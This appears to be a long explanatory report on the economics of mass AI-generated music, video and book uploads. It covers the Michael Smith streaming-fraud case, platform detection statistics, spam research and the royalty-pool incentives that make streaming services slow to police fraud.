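# Why platforms, distributors and payment firms under-police mass AI-generated uploads, and which controls work

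## How mass AI uploads travel from generator to payout

Generative AI systems turn a short written request into a song, video, picture or book, and each additional item costs almost nothing. Most people use them for amusement or ordinary work, but some publish the results in bulk. A mass uploader is a person or firm that publishes large quantities of synthetic media (audio, images, video or text made wholly or mainly by AI) and expects to earn very little on each item, through royalties, a share of advertising income, or sales. People did this before AI with copied e-books and recycled footage, but they had to find the material first.

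The intermediaries between a mass uploader and the audience or the money are platforms, distributors, advertising exchanges, web hosts, banks and payment processors. Each could stop some of the traffic but would lose something by doing so, and they disagree about how much to stop. Tidal, a music streaming service owned by the payments company Block, will start deleting all wholly AI-generated recordings on 9 December 2026, while Spotify and Apple Music have preferred to label, filter or license them, as Houghton reported in *TIDAL Bans 100% AI Music, Deleting 29 Million Tracks* (2026).

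### One song, from generator to bank account

Music is the best-documented route, partly because of a criminal case. Michael Smith, a North Carolina musician, collected royalties on AI-made songs that his own bots played. In October 2026 a federal court in New York sentenced him to 18 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). The details that follow are the prosecutors' account, taken from the indictment, the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024). Most uploaders are not criminals and work on a far smaller scale than Smith did, but their songs take much the same path.

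The songs now usually come from a website such as Suno, which sells monthly subscriptions. Smith started in 2018, before such sites existed, and contracted with the head of an AI music company for 1,000 to 10,000 songs a month. He agreed to pay $2,000 a month or 15% of the streaming revenue, whichever was greater, so the supplier could earn more if the songs got more plays. The files arrived with strings of letters and digits for names. Smith gave them titles such as "Zygotic Washstands" and credited them to artists such as "Calm Baseball".

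Next the uploader opens an account with a distributor, a company such as DistroKid or TuneCore that delivers independent musicians' recordings to the streaming services and passes back the royalties. Distributors make their money from uploaders, through subscriptions, fees per release or a cut of the royalties, and a single upload can reach every large service at once. Their contracts, including the terms Smith accepted, forbid artificial streaming, which means plays that bots or paid accounts generate to raise royalties or chart position.

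The streaming service then stores the song and offers it to listeners. Its income comes from subscribers and advertisers, not from uploaders. The service also recommends songs through software and human editors. An unknown song finds few listeners without these recommendations, so they are a separate point of control. In October 2026 Spotify removed more than 50 million songs that it considered AI spam from its recommendations but left them in the catalogue, as Landymore noted in *Tidal Bans AI Music, Moves to Delete 29 Million Slop Songs* (2026).

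Smith used bots instead of relying on recommendations. He had as many as 10,000 bot accounts at a time, many of them on discounted family plans, and paid for them with debit cards that a card company supplied in dozens of false names. About $1.3 million of the royalties went back into those cards, so the streaming services were collecting subscription fees from the accounts that defrauded them. He needed AI to produce enough songs, because a billion plays of one song would have drawn attention at once, while the same plays spread over tens of thousands of songs made each look like an ordinary obscure song. In an October 2018 email, he asked for "a TON of content with small amounts of Streams".

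Each play earns two royalties, which together often come to less than a cent. One, for the recording, goes from the service to the distributor and then to the uploader. The other, for the composition, goes through collecting bodies, namely performance rights organisations and, in the United States, a nonprofit called the Mechanical Licensing Collective. Both usually come out of a royalty pool, a part of the service's revenue that rights holders divide according to their share of total streams, so fake plays take money from other musicians. The money ends up in a bank, which earns fees and the use of the deposit. Some of Smith's royalties went to an account in the name of SMH Entertainment.

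Some of these companies noticed signs of fraud. In March 2018 one distributor told Smith that a song of his fitted the pattern of streaming abuse, and by October it had complaints from several services and planned to withdraw all his releases. In March 2019 a streaming service reported him to a different distributor. That June he was making about $110,000 a month, and the scheme continued until 2024. The indictment put the total at more than $10 million, while VICE's *How Deezer Is Fighting Fraudulent Streams* later put it at more than $8 million.

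### Videos, books and advertisements

Video uploaders don't need a distributor. They upload directly to YouTube or a similar platform, which stores the video, recommends it, sells advertising around it and, once the channel has passed an eligibility threshold, pays the uploader a share of the ad revenue. The platform controls nearly every step between the generator and the payout, and it earns money on each view of a monetised video, whether a person or an AI made it.

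Self-published books take a similar path. On Amazon's Kindle Direct Publishing, the uploader supplies a text and a cover. Amazon lists the book, prints copies to order, charges the buyer, keeps its share and pays the uploader a royalty. Books in Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription library, earn from a monthly fund that Amazon divides by pages read. This resembles the royalty pool in music and gives uploaders the same incentive to fake page reads.

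The uploader of an advertisement pays the platform, or an advertising exchange (an automated market for advertising space), before anyone has bought anything, and hopes to recover the cost from customers who click through to a shop. This route therefore involves companies that a musician rarely deals with as a seller. A web host charges rent. A payment processor, an acquiring bank and card networks such as Visa and Mastercard each take a small part of every sale. The acquiring bank holds the merchant's card account and answers to the card networks for the merchant's conduct.

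### How much arrives, and how much anyone hears

The longest public series comes from Deezer, a French streaming service that has run an AI detector on the tracks delivered to it since January 2025. MusicRadar's *Slop of the pops* gives the first figures, and Music Business Worldwide's *75,000 AI-generated tracks now flood Deezer daily* gives those for the following winter. The July 2026 figures are from Paste's *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated*, and the latest are from Deezer's own release, Wendel (2026), *AI music toggle lets users filter content*. The last column below is calculated from the two before it.

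| Date | Fully AI tracks a day | Share of deliveries | All other tracks a day (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | | |
| June 2025 | about 20,000 | 18% | 91,000 |
| September 2025 | 30,000 | | |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | | |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 94,000 |
| April 2026 | almost 75,000 | 44% | 95,000 |
| July 2026 | 90,000 | over 50% | under 90,000 |
| October 2026 | nearly 90,000 | over 50% on peak days | |

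The last column is rough because the published numbers are round, but it suggests that AI tracks mostly added to a fairly steady flow of other music rather than replacing it. Growth also seems to have stalled since the summer, at least in what Deezer can detect. Deezer says it detected more than 42 million AI tracks between January 2025 and August 2026. The daily counts add up to about 30 million, and the difference may be older tracks that the detector found when it scanned the existing catalogue.

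Other services report similar figures. Tidal classed 43% of deliveries in the 90 days before its November 2026 announcement as wholly AI-generated, and the share peaked above 60% on 6 November. It expects to reject 80,000 to 85,000 tracks a day once its ban starts, according to Houghton. That is close to Deezer's count, which is consistent with distributors sending the same files to every service. Apple Music's share in April 2026 was lower, at more than a third of deliveries, according to AppleInsider's *AI songs are flooding Apple Music*.

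AI tracks account for a much smaller share of listening than of uploads. Apple put them below 0.5% of usage. On Deezer, fully AI-generated tracks account for 1% to 3% of streams, and Deezer judged 85% of those streams in 2025 to be fraudulent, according to its *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026). These figures imply that fraudulent plays of AI tracks made up roughly 0.9% to 2.6% of all streams, and real people's plays of them about 0.2% to 0.5%, which is close to Apple's number. Both ranges depend on how well Deezer detects bots, and its October release gives the more cautious "up to 85%". Deezer also keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations, so their share of listening may be lower there than on other services. It sells its detector to other companies, which gives it some commercial interest in a high fraud rate.

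Apple says stream manipulation of every kind accounts for less than 0.5% of plays on Apple Music, and that in 2025 it excluded about 2 billion manipulated streams and returned the money to the pool, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple Music shares what it is doing to 'keep music fair'*. That percentage is lower than what Deezer finds in AI tracks alone. Apple Music has no free tier, which makes bot accounts more expensive to run, but the two companies may also count differently.

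Tidal had tagged 27 million tracks, 6.3% of its catalogue, as AI-generated, and 96% of them had no plays in three months. According to Music Business Worldwide's *TIDAL to automatically tag AI-generated music… and block it from earning royalties*, Tidal stopped paying royalties on such tracks at the end of June, so for most or all of those three months nobody had a reason to point bots at them. The same songs may well have had plays on services that still paid.

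There seems to be no comparable data series for video or books. YouTube and Amazon ask uploaders to disclose some uses of AI, but neither appears to publish the totals, so estimates for both media are weak.

### What under-policing means

Economists usually judge whether a company does enough about abuse by the total harm to everyone affected. If each extra euro spent on control prevents a little less harm than the one before, spending is worthwhile until the last euro prevents exactly one euro of harm, whoever would have suffered it. A company that bears only a tenth of the harm will stop much sooner, when the last euro still prevents ten euros of harm, because only one of those ten is its own. Under-policing is the gap between these two stopping points, and even a careful, honest company can fall into it.

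The total has to include the harm that controls cause. When a company wrongly treats legitimate human work or permitted AI-assisted work as abuse (a false positive), the musician loses income, but the company may lose almost nothing. A company that ignores these errors can over-police by the same benchmark.

People disagree about the benchmark mostly because they disagree about what belongs in the total. Most of these uploads are legal. Apple Music allows AI-generated songs, and Tidal did until it changed its policy. Some have an audience. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) notes that two self-declared AI projects, Xania Monet and Breaking Rust, have reached the Billboard charts. And a song that nobody plays takes nothing from the royalty pool. On this view, the upload counts are alarming but matter little, and the harm worth preventing is fraud and impersonation.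 Before it decided on the ban, Tidal had removed more than 65,000 tracks on suspicion of impersonating artists, a tiny part of the 27 million.

Artists' groups count more than that as harm. When listeners choose an AI song over a human one, the human musician's share of the pool falls just as it does when a bot plays the AI song, and these groups consider that an injury, particularly if the generator was trained on their recordings. Economists would normally call it competition. Tidal argued that the volume of uploads also buries the music its subscribers are looking for. Some AI music reaches people who didn't knowingly choose it. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that, of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, nearly 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists, while 74% of streaming users in a separate survey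 thought they had none. One track is a low threshold, and people who switch to Deezer may not be typical, but the finding suggests that the uploads don't all go unheard.

The narrow total includes fraud, impersonation, clutter and the cost of screening, but excludes lawful competition. It is the safer basis for argument because a company that polices uploads too little by this measure also does so by the wider one, as long as its controls do not catch many legitimate songs.

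### What makes a step a chokepoint

Even a company that wants to stop abuse may achieve little, because the uploader can go elsewhere. Control is more likely to work at a chokepoint, a step that every abuser must pass through, that few firms control, and that is slow or costly to replace. If some abusers can avoid the step, control there stops only the others. If hundreds of firms offer it, abusers can use the laxest one. If they can quickly find a replacement, the result is displacement, the movement of the abuse to another service, method or country.

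The song's route does badly on these tests. Generation looks concentrated, since 94% of the tracks that Tidal tagged came from Suno, though detectors are best at finding output from generators they know, and Smith had a supplier years before Suno opened. Nearly everyone who wants to be on the large streaming services needs a distributor, but there are many distributors, and the indictment mentions three that Smith used. There are few large streaming services, but an uploader who loses access to one can still use the others. Everyone who wants to be paid needs an account to receive the money, and whether this stage passes the tests depends on how hard it is to open a second account in another name.

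Card networks come closer to passing the test. Only a few matter in most countries, and a shop that loses card payments cannot easily find another way to charge strangers. But card networks matter when uploads advertise something for sale, whereas a mass uploader of songs can collect royalties by bank transfer and never needs to accept a card.

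## What a mass uploader earns and what it costs

When an uploader loses one route, the money the work brings in mostly determines whether they give up or try another. Because each item costs so little to produce, bulk uploading can be profitable at success rates that would put an ordinary publisher out of business.

### The profit equation

Over a given period, say a year, a mass uploader's profit is:

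Profit = (N × p × v) − (N × c) − F

N is the number of items published, p is the chance that an item earns anything, v is the average income from an item that does, and c is the cost of making and uploading one item. F is the total of fixed costs, such as accounts and software.

Each extra item adds p × v to income on average and c to costs. If p × v is larger than c, expected profit rises with every item the uploader publishes. If it is smaller, the uploader can expect to lose money at any volume. The lowest success rate that covers the cost of an item is therefore c divided by v.

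*Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008), a study of email spam, put the cost of advertising by post at 25 cents to $1 per recipient and the cost of sending spam at a little under $80 per million messages. If a sale brings the advertiser $50, a 25-cent letter breaks even with one buyer per 200 recipients, and the email with about one per 625,000. An item that costs nothing is profitable on average if it has any chance of producing a sale.

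The equation doesn't account for p and v falling as N grows, because listeners have limited time and each new song competes with those already there. New uploaders should keep arriving until the average new item earns about what it costs. If that is right, nearly free production should fill the catalogue with songs that nobody plays, and low average earnings don't mean that the uploads are about to stop.

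Each kind of control changes a different term:

| Term | Controls that change it | How an uploader can respond |
|---|---|---|
| N, items published | Upload limits, limits on accounts per person | Open more accounts |
| p, chance of earning | Filters, deletion, removal from recommendations | Publish more items |
| v, income per success | Demonetisation, minimum-play rules, withheld royalties, loss of card payments | Move to a service that still pays |
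| c, cost per item | Fees per upload, higher generator prices, checks that take a person's time | Publish fewer, better items |
| F, fixed costs | Identity checks, account closures, fines, prosecution | Spread the cost over more items |

A filter that halves p also halves income, but an uploader whose items cost nothing to make can restore it by publishing twice as many. Publishing more also spreads out any fixed cost, so $1,000 adds 10 cents to each of 10,000 items but only a tenth of a cent to each of a million. A per-item fee avoids this problem because the total charge grows with N. Cutting v to zero ends the profit regardless of the other terms, provided that nearly every service that pays does the same.

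Advertisements differ from songs and books because the uploader pays for placement. This keeps c well above zero even when AI makes the advertisement for free, so a moderate fall in p or v may turn a profit into a loss.

### Spam: 350 million emails and 28 sales

Spam had almost the same economics, and researchers have measured its success rate directly. In spring 2008, Kanich and colleagues studied Storm, a botnet (a network of computers that criminals have infected and control remotely). Some machines, called workers, sent the spam. Others, called proxies, relayed instructions from the criminals' servers to the workers and reports back.

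The researchers ran eight proxies of their own. When instructions for an online pharmacy's campaign passed through, the proxies changed the links in the emails so that anyone who clicked reached the researchers' copy of the pharmacy's site. Visitors could fill a shopping basket, but the checkout button led to an error page, and the site never asked for card details. The researchers counted each attempt to check out as a sale. Their proxies caused no extra spam, because the workers would otherwise have used someone else's proxy.

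The campaign lasted 26 days, and most of the losses came early:

| Stage | Number | Share of emails |
|---|---|---|
| Emails that Storm tried to send | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Emails that mail servers accepted (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 23.8% |
| Visits to the site, without automated crawlers | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Attempts to buy | 28 | 0.000008% |

The campaign made one sale for every 12.4 million emails. The 28 sales totaled $2,731.88, or nearly $100 each, and all but one included male-enhancement products. Because their proxies handled only about 1.5% of Storm's workers, the researchers estimated that the whole botnet brought in roughly $7,000 a day, or $9,500 on days when the campaign was running. A campaign that never paused would have brought in about $3.5 million a year.

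These estimates are shaky. Some of the 28 buyers might have changed their minds or had their cards declined. With so few sales, chance alone could have produced anything from about 19 to 40. Kanich and colleagues warned other researchers not to apply the rate to other campaigns, and called the assumption behind their annual figure dangerous.

The campaign took in about $7.90 per million emails. Pharmacies of this kind generally paid spammers a commission, which the researchers estimated at 40% to 50% after a brief look at the market, so the spammer would have kept at most about $4 per million. A spammer who paid the going rate of nearly $80 per million to have the emails sent would have lost about 95% of the money.

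Storm kept sending the pharmacy spam, so Kanich and colleagues inferred that the botnet's owners were running the campaign themselves. As further evidence, they noted that email addresses stolen from infected computers later turned up on the campaign's mailing lists. On hijacked machines c was close to zero, and the main cost was F, which the researchers guessed was about the pay of two or three good programmers. Storm also sent spam that infected perhaps 3,500 to 8,500 new computers a day, which replaced lost capacity.

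Filters lowered p. Of about 41,000 workers that reported on their deliveries, 81% appeared on a widely used blacklist, most of them before the researchers saw them receive orders to send spam. Hotmail delivered none of the campaign's emails to the researchers' test inboxes. The campaign still made sales, and Kanich and colleagues observed that filtering had historically pushed spammers to send more email.

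They were more hopeful about raising the spammer's costs. If margins were this thin, even a modest new expense could make a campaign unprofitable. A charge of a thousandth of a cent per email would have been more than twice what the spammer earned. Storm sent its email from infected computers, though, so the owners of those computers would have paid the charge.

*PharmaLeaks* (McCoy, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2012) uses internal records from three affiliate programmes, GlavMed, SpamIt and Rx-Promotion, to study the pharmacies that spammers advertised. An affiliate programme runs the shop and pays independent advertisers a commission on the customers they bring, so v, for a spammer, is the commission rather than the price of the pills. The three programmes processed more than $170 million of orders over four years, according to the journalist Brian Krebs, a co-author of the paper (Krebs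 on Security, 2012). A 2016 blog summary of the paper puts sales at over $185 million. Either figure works out at more than $40 million a year, about twelve times the estimate for Storm. That makes $3.5 million look plausible for a single botnet, though the estimates may cover different years.

*The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimated that spam cost American companies and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. That is about $100 of harm for every dollar of revenue. The ratio omits costs outside the United States, which makes it too low, but it also depends heavily on the value assigned to the time people spend on unwanted email.

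At that ratio, society could spend many dollars to deprive spammers of one and still come out ahead. The ratio is probably lower for royalty fraud, because the direct loss roughly equals what the fraudster collects, though screening and cluttered catalogues add to the cost. No comparable estimate seems to exist for lawful mass uploads.

### Break-even for 10,000 songs

To do the same calculation for music, suppose that a generator costs $30 a month for 2,000 songs, a distributor charges $25 a year for unlimited uploads, and each play earns 0.3 cents. The first two figures are round assumptions about consumer subscriptions, not any company's listed prices. The third comes from a 2024 email in which, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's indictment, Michael Smith boasted of $12 million in royalties from more than 4 billion plays.

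Ten thousand songs would then take five months and cost $150 to generate and $25 to distribute, a total of 1.75 cents a song. The uploader would break even at about 58,000 plays, or about six per song.

Most of the songs will get no plays. If only 400 of the 10,000 found listeners, roughly the proportion of tagged tracks that had any plays on Tidal, they would need about 146 plays each. If only one did, it would need all 58,000, which is a modest hit. On services that pay nothing for songs below a minimum number of plays, plays spread thinly across many songs earn nothing, so the uploader needs a few songs that do fairly well.

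The uploader's time matters more than the subscription prices. If each song takes one minute of work at $15 an hour, the labour for 10,000 songs costs $2,500, more than fourteen times as much as the subscriptions, and the break-even point rises to 89 plays per song. People who have automated the uploading therefore have an advantage. This also suggests that a control can work without costing much money, as long as it requires a person's attention for every item.

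Bought plays change the equation, because the uploader now pays for each play as well as for each song. The profit on a play is the royalty minus the price of the play. The break-even number of plays is the cost of the songs divided by that difference:

| Case | Cost of 10,000 songs | Kept per play | Break-even plays | Plays per song |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real listeners, automated uploading | $175 | 0.3 cents | 58,000 | 6 |
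| Real listeners, one minute of paid work per song | $2,675 | 0.3 cents | 892,000 | 89 |
| Real listeners, $1 fee per song | $10,175 | 0.3 cents | 3.4 million | 339 |
| Bought plays at 0.1 cents | $175 | 0.2 cents | 87,500 | 9 |
| Bought plays at 0.2 cents | $175 | 0.1 cents | 175,000 | 18 |
| Bought plays at 0.3 cents or more | $175 | nothing | never | never |

Uploaders cannot control how many real people listen, and most will probably get too few plays. But they can buy as many plays as they are willing to pay for. If each bought play costs less than it earns, an uploader can make almost any amount until somebody notices.

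Detection reduces that margin because the fraudster still pays for fake plays that the service identifies and refuses to pay royalties on. If plays cost 0.1 cents and earn 0.3, the fraud starts to lose money once the service catches more than two thirds of them. The break-even share is one minus the ratio of the price of a play to its royalty. When plays are cheap, the service therefore has to catch a very large share of them, and anything that makes fake accounts more expensive lowers that share.

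### The Smith case

Smith's scheme, which ran from 2017 to 2024, shows how much a large operation can earn. In an October 2017 email to himself, he estimated that 661,440 plays a day at half a cent each would earn about $1.2 million a year. He had no AI songs then. He first used a music publicist's catalogue and later tried selling fake plays to other musicians, but neither gave him enough songs to spread the plays over. By June 2019 he was making $110,000 a month from AI songs, close to what he had predicted. In a single month of 2023, his bots played his songs 80.9 million times, according to WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026). At 0.3 cents each, those plays would have been worth about $243,000.

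The songs cost him more than they would now. In June 2019 the head of the AI company and a music promoter were each taking 10% of the proceeds. Even if the company was delivering the contract's maximum of 10,000 songs a month, its share came to at least $1.10 a song, about seventy times the generator price in the example above.

This made little difference to Smith, because each of his songs had so many plays. If he had 500,000 songs (the indictment has "hundreds of thousands"), 4 billion plays would be 8,000 per song, far above every break-even point in the table. A fee of a dollar per song would have cost him about $500,000 out of $12 million. Cheaper generation has probably helped uploaders who hope for real listeners more than it has helped fraudsters like Smith, whose main difficulty was getting enough songs at any price.

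His plays were also cheap. He spent $1.3 million on bot accounts, or about 0.03 cents a play over 4 billion plays, and kept 0.24 cents of each 0.3-cent royalty after his partners took 20%. On these figures, the bots would have lost money only if the services had refused to pay for more than about 86% of his plays. The true share is probably lower, because the $1.3 million covers only 2020 to 2023, and he also paid for cloud computers and for people to open accounts. If each play actually cost him three times as much, the share falls to about 59%.

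When services and distributors challenged him, he denied everything and carried on. In March and April 2023 the Mechanical Licensing Collective stopped his payments, and his representatives replied that he had written all the songs himself.

Smith pleaded guilty on 19 March 2026 to one count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud, which carries at most five years in prison, and agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64, according to Help Net Security's *Fake AI songs streamed billions of times, netting fraudster $10 million*. The forfeiture figure is more reliable than the indictment's $10 million or his boast of $12 million, because he accepted it in court. If he earned closer to $8 million, his average royalty was about 0.2 cents a play, and the 10,000 songs in the example would need nine plays each rather than six.

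Prosecutors asked for a sentence of nearly four years. Smith's lawyers argued that he should not go to prison, because the fraud had hardly affected any individual musician and the publicity was deterrent enough (Cooke, 2026, *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster*). Prosecutors and industry groups disputed both points. The judge, John Koeltl, called the fraud "extremely serious", cited how long it had gone on, and sentenced Smith to 18 months.

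The lawyers' first argument is a poor one for leniency. A few million dollars over seven years is a tiny part of what streaming services pay out, and any one musician would usually lose too little to notice, but the same would be true of almost any fraud on a large shared fund.

The second argument depends on the chance of punishment, and the profit equation gives a rough idea of how high that chance would have to be. Suppose a fraudster who is caught loses everything he made and also serves a prison term that he would pay the same amount again to avoid. The fraud is then a bad bet only if the chance of being caught is above one in two. If he would pay three times as much to avoid prison, the threshold falls to one in four. The real chance has presumably been far lower, since Cooke describes Smith's conviction as the first of a streaming fraudster in the United States and one of the first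 anywhere, after an earlier case in Denmark. The Music Fights Fraud Alliance, an industry group, similarly told the court of a "perceived lack of a legal risk".

Forfeiture may also recover less than the sum Smith agreed to. He told the judge that he hoped to work in audio production after prison so he could pay back the $8 million.

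## Why streaming services with a shared royalty pool are slow to act

Streaming services and distributors had noticed signs of Michael Smith's fraud by 2019, yet he kept collecting royalties until 2024. One likely reason is that the money he took did not belong to the services.

### The decision rule

A company that looks after its own profits polices abuse until more effort would cost more than it saves the company. It ignores losses that fall on others unless somebody makes it pay for them.

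Let e be spending on policing, L(e) the abuse losses that the company bears, and H(e) the losses that everyone else bears. Both losses fall as e rises, but by less with each added dollar. The company stops spending where −L′(e) = 1, which means that the last dollar reduces its own losses by exactly a dollar. The benchmark for under-policing also includes H, so it sets spending where −L′(e) − H′(e) = 1.

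### A pool of $100 million

Suppose a service puts 70% of its revenue, or $100 million, into the royalty pool and keeps the other 30%, about $43 million. If every play is genuine, rights holders share $100 million. If 1% of plays are fake, honest rights holders share $99 million, the fraudster collects $1 million, and the service still keeps about $43 million.

A rate of 1% is realistic. It is near the bottom of the range that Deezer's figures imply for fake plays of AI tracks alone, although Deezer pays no royalties on the fake plays it catches.

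A service may gain a little from fraud when fraudsters buy subscriptions for their bots. If all of the $1.3 million that Smith put on his debit cards paid for subscriptions, and the services kept 30% of it, they made about $390,000 from him. When a service catches fake plays, the money saved goes to rights holders, not to the service. At the 0.3 cents a play that Smith reported, the 2 billion manipulated streams that Apple excluded in 2025 would have earned about $6 million.

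This argument depends on the pool being a fixed share of revenue. If a service owed a fixed sum for every play, it would pay for the fake plays itself and so have a direct financial reason to catch them.

The loss from fake plays is spread among rights holders in proportion to their genuine plays. If 1% of plays on a $100 million pool are fake, a record label with a quarter of the genuine plays loses $250,000, and a musician who would have earned $500 loses $5. The musician will probably never notice, but the label can afford to employ someone to look for such losses.

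To see how the decision rule works here, suppose that the service can buy screening in units of $100,000 and that each unit catches less fraud than the one before. Suppose also that fraud costs the service something too, through complaints and clutter, equal to either 10% or 30% of what the rights holders lose. The numbers are invented:

| Unit of screening | Saves rights holders | Saves the service, at 10% | Saves the service, at 30% |
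|---|---|---|---|
| First | $400,000 | $40,000 | $120,000 |
| Second | $250,000 | $25,000 | $75,000 |
| Third | $150,000 | $15,000 | $45,000 |
| Fourth | $60,000 | $6,000 | $18,000 |

The first three units are worth buying when everyone's losses are counted. A service that bears 10% of the losses buys none of them, and a service that bears 30% buys one. If the price of a unit falls to $50,000, the service that bears 30% buys two and the other still buys none.

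So a service may tighten its rules even when the amount of fraud hasn't changed, either because someone makes it bear more of the loss or because screening gets cheaper. Both seem to have happened in 2026.

### What the uploads cost the service

The most obvious cost is storage. In his article on Tidal's ban, Houghton calls hosting the AI tracks a waste of server space, but the cost is probably small. If each track took up 50 megabytes across all formats, Tidal's 27 million tagged tracks would fill 1.35 million gigabytes. Storing them would cost about $324,000 a year at 2 cents per gigabyte a month, a rough guess at the price of cloud storage, and delivering tracks that nobody plays costs almost nothing.

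Staff probably cost more, since they have to answer impersonated artists, argue with distributors and investigate suspicious accounts. But their workload grows more with complaints than with uploads, and a track that nobody hears rarely prompts a complaint.

Clutter in search results and recommendations could drive subscribers away. That can't have happened often on Tidal, where hardly any of the tagged tracks had plays, though some may have got in the way of searches. Tracks that do find listeners are a bigger risk, because subscribers may feel deceived when they learn that the music is AI-generated. In the 2026 Deezer-Ipsos survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, 72% of streaming users wanted to know when their service recommended fully AI-generated music, as Wendel reports. Luminate, an entertainment data company, found that net interest in the use of AI in music fell from −13% to −20%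 between May and November 2025, according to Michigan Public.

Still, it's not clear that distrust costs services much money. In the 2026 survey, 41% of streaming users wanted to filter out fully AI-generated music, down from 45% a year earlier. And in a blind test of two AI songs and one human one for the 2025 survey, 97% of people couldn't tell which was which, according to Deezer's October release. People who can't hear the difference have no reason to complain until they learn about it from an AI label or a newspaper, so a service that labels AI music may get more complaints, at least at first, than one that doesn't.

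### What it costs to act

Detection has become fairly cheap, but its mistakes may cost more. Deezer licenses its detector to other companies, and Tidal uses one from Ircam Amplify, the commercial arm of a French music research institute. Ircam Amplify puts its false positive rate below 0.02%. Tidal's figures imply that it receives about 190,000 tracks a day, of which about 108,000 are not wholly AI-generated. At a 0.02% false positive rate, Tidal would wrongly reject about 22 tracks a day, or 8,000 a year. At the same rate, scanning the roughly 400 million tracks in its catalogue that it has not tagged as AI would wrongly flag about 80,000, more than the 65,000 tracks that Tidal had removed for suspected impersonation.

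When a service wrongly removes a recording, it can face an appeal and some bad publicity, but the musician loses the income. The decision rule therefore predicts that a service will take too little care to avoid wrongful removals, just as it does with fraud. Label pressure is unlikely to correct this, because a major label can presumably get a removed recording restored with a phone call. Independent musicians have no such contact and are the most exposed to errors.

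A service also has to decide what counts as AI music. Sam Duboff, who runs artist policy at Spotify, described that line as hard to draw in TechCentral.ie's *Spotify removes 75m AI 'slop' tracks from its platform* (2026). Spotify's "AI Persona" badges avoid the problem by marking profiles that don't represent a real person, whatever tools made the songs. Spotify argues that it can determine whether a profile represents a real person, according to NPR's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026).

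A service that cut off a careless distributor would also lose thousands of legitimate musicians, because distributors send AI and human music through the same feed. Some AI acts are commercially valuable. The poet behind Xania Monet, an AI act that has charted, signed a multimillion-dollar record deal.

Some services also plan to sell AI music tools or belong to companies that make them. Spotify intends to launch a tool for AI covers and remixes in early 2027 and may charge $4 to $5 a month, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify plans Q1 2027 launch for AI covers and remixes tool* (2026). Google, which owns YouTube, has a music generator called Lyria. Neither company could easily ban AI music outright while selling tools to make it.

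### Why the rules tightened in 2026

The services took their main steps in this order. The dates for Bandcamp and Apple's labels come from *Tidal Music takes a stand against AI music* (Giella, 2026) and *Apple Music's Big AI Test* (Barmack, 2026).

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | Deezer starts detecting AI tracks |
| June 2025 | Deezer starts labelling them |
| September 2025 | Spotify announces a spam filter and more than 75 million deletions |
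| January 2026 | Bandcamp, an online music shop, bans AI songs |
| March 2026 | Apple Music introduces tags with which suppliers disclose AI use |
| June 2026 | Tidal stops paying royalties on wholly AI-generated tracks |
| July 2026 | Deezer starts deleting some AI tracks |
| August 2026 | Spotify announces AI Persona badges, and Apple a "Made With AI" label |
| October 2026 | Spotify takes 50 million songs out of recommendations |
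| November 2026 | Tidal announces its ban |
| December 2026 | YouTube stops paying subscription royalties on fully AI-generated tracks |

The volume of AI uploads must have had some influence on the services that began to take money away from tracks they had tolerated. AI's share of deliveries to Deezer had more than doubled in a year, and Tidal found that labelling AI tracks and denying them royalties had not stopped the uploads. But AI's share of listening stayed low, so volume alone doesn't explain the change.

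The best evidence about motives comes from YouTube. Music executives lobbied it for months to drop fully AI-generated songs from subscription payouts, and pressed Spotify to do the same, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in *YouTube says AI music was 'pulling money away from human artists'* (Constantin, 2026). Waleed Diab, who runs YouTube's business with record labels, told the newspaper that a flood of low-effort music "was pulling market share and money away from human artists". He also said the financial effect on artists had not been significant so far, and declined to say how much AI music YouTube carries.

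Diab's two statements are compatible because a small share of a large sum can still be a lot of money. YouTube paid the music industry more than $8 billion between July 2024 and June 2025, according to YouTube's *The right side of history*. If AI tracks had taken 0.5% of that, Apple's upper limit for their share of usage, they would have cost other rights holders up to $40 million. That figure is too high for subscriptions alone, since the $8 billion includes advertising money. If the effect on artists was as small as Diab said, the labels' complaints probably did more than the losses to change YouTube's mind.

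The design of the new rule also supports this. Diab told Flynn (2026), in *YouTube cracks down on AI-generated music*, that fully AI-generated songs can still earn advertising money on YouTube but can't draw on the shared pool. YouTube uses the same detection in both cases, but paying AI songs from the shared pool reduces the labels' income, while showing an advertisement with an AI song doesn't reduce what YouTube owes on other songs. If the subscription pool is a fixed share of revenue, the change also costs YouTube nothing in royalties. YouTube's announcement, Diab (2026), *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*, opened with praise from Universal Music Group's chief digital officer, who called the change "a very meaningful step".

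Labels can put pressure on a service in ways that musicians can't. Subscribers expect to find nearly every famous song, and a service can't replace the catalogue of Universal, Sony or Warner. A label can therefore threaten to withhold its recordings or ask for better terms when a licence comes up for renewal. In the invented table, this moves the service from the 10% column to the 30% column, because the service then bears part of the rights holders' loss.

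The labels had also been applying public pressure. In July 2026 their trade body, the Recording Industry Association of America, promoted a labelling scheme for streaming services (Curl, 2026, *Music Industry Launches AI Labeling Initiative for Streaming Platforms*). Later that month the major labels asked for a worldwide ban on AI songs in the charts (Tate, 2026, *Major labels call for AI slop songs to be banned*). In September Sony and Universal joined other music companies in a new group against streaming fraud (Law360, *Sony, Universal Join Push Against Music Streaming Fraud*). Artists' groups had made the same complaint about diluted royalties in an open letter in February, but they have no catalogue to withhold from the services.

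The labels' interests differ somewhat from the musicians'. Universal and Warner have signed licensing deals with AI song generators, including some they had sued, so they have reason to object to AI music that takes a share of the pool without paying them, but less reason to object to AI music in general.

### Did small services act first, and why?

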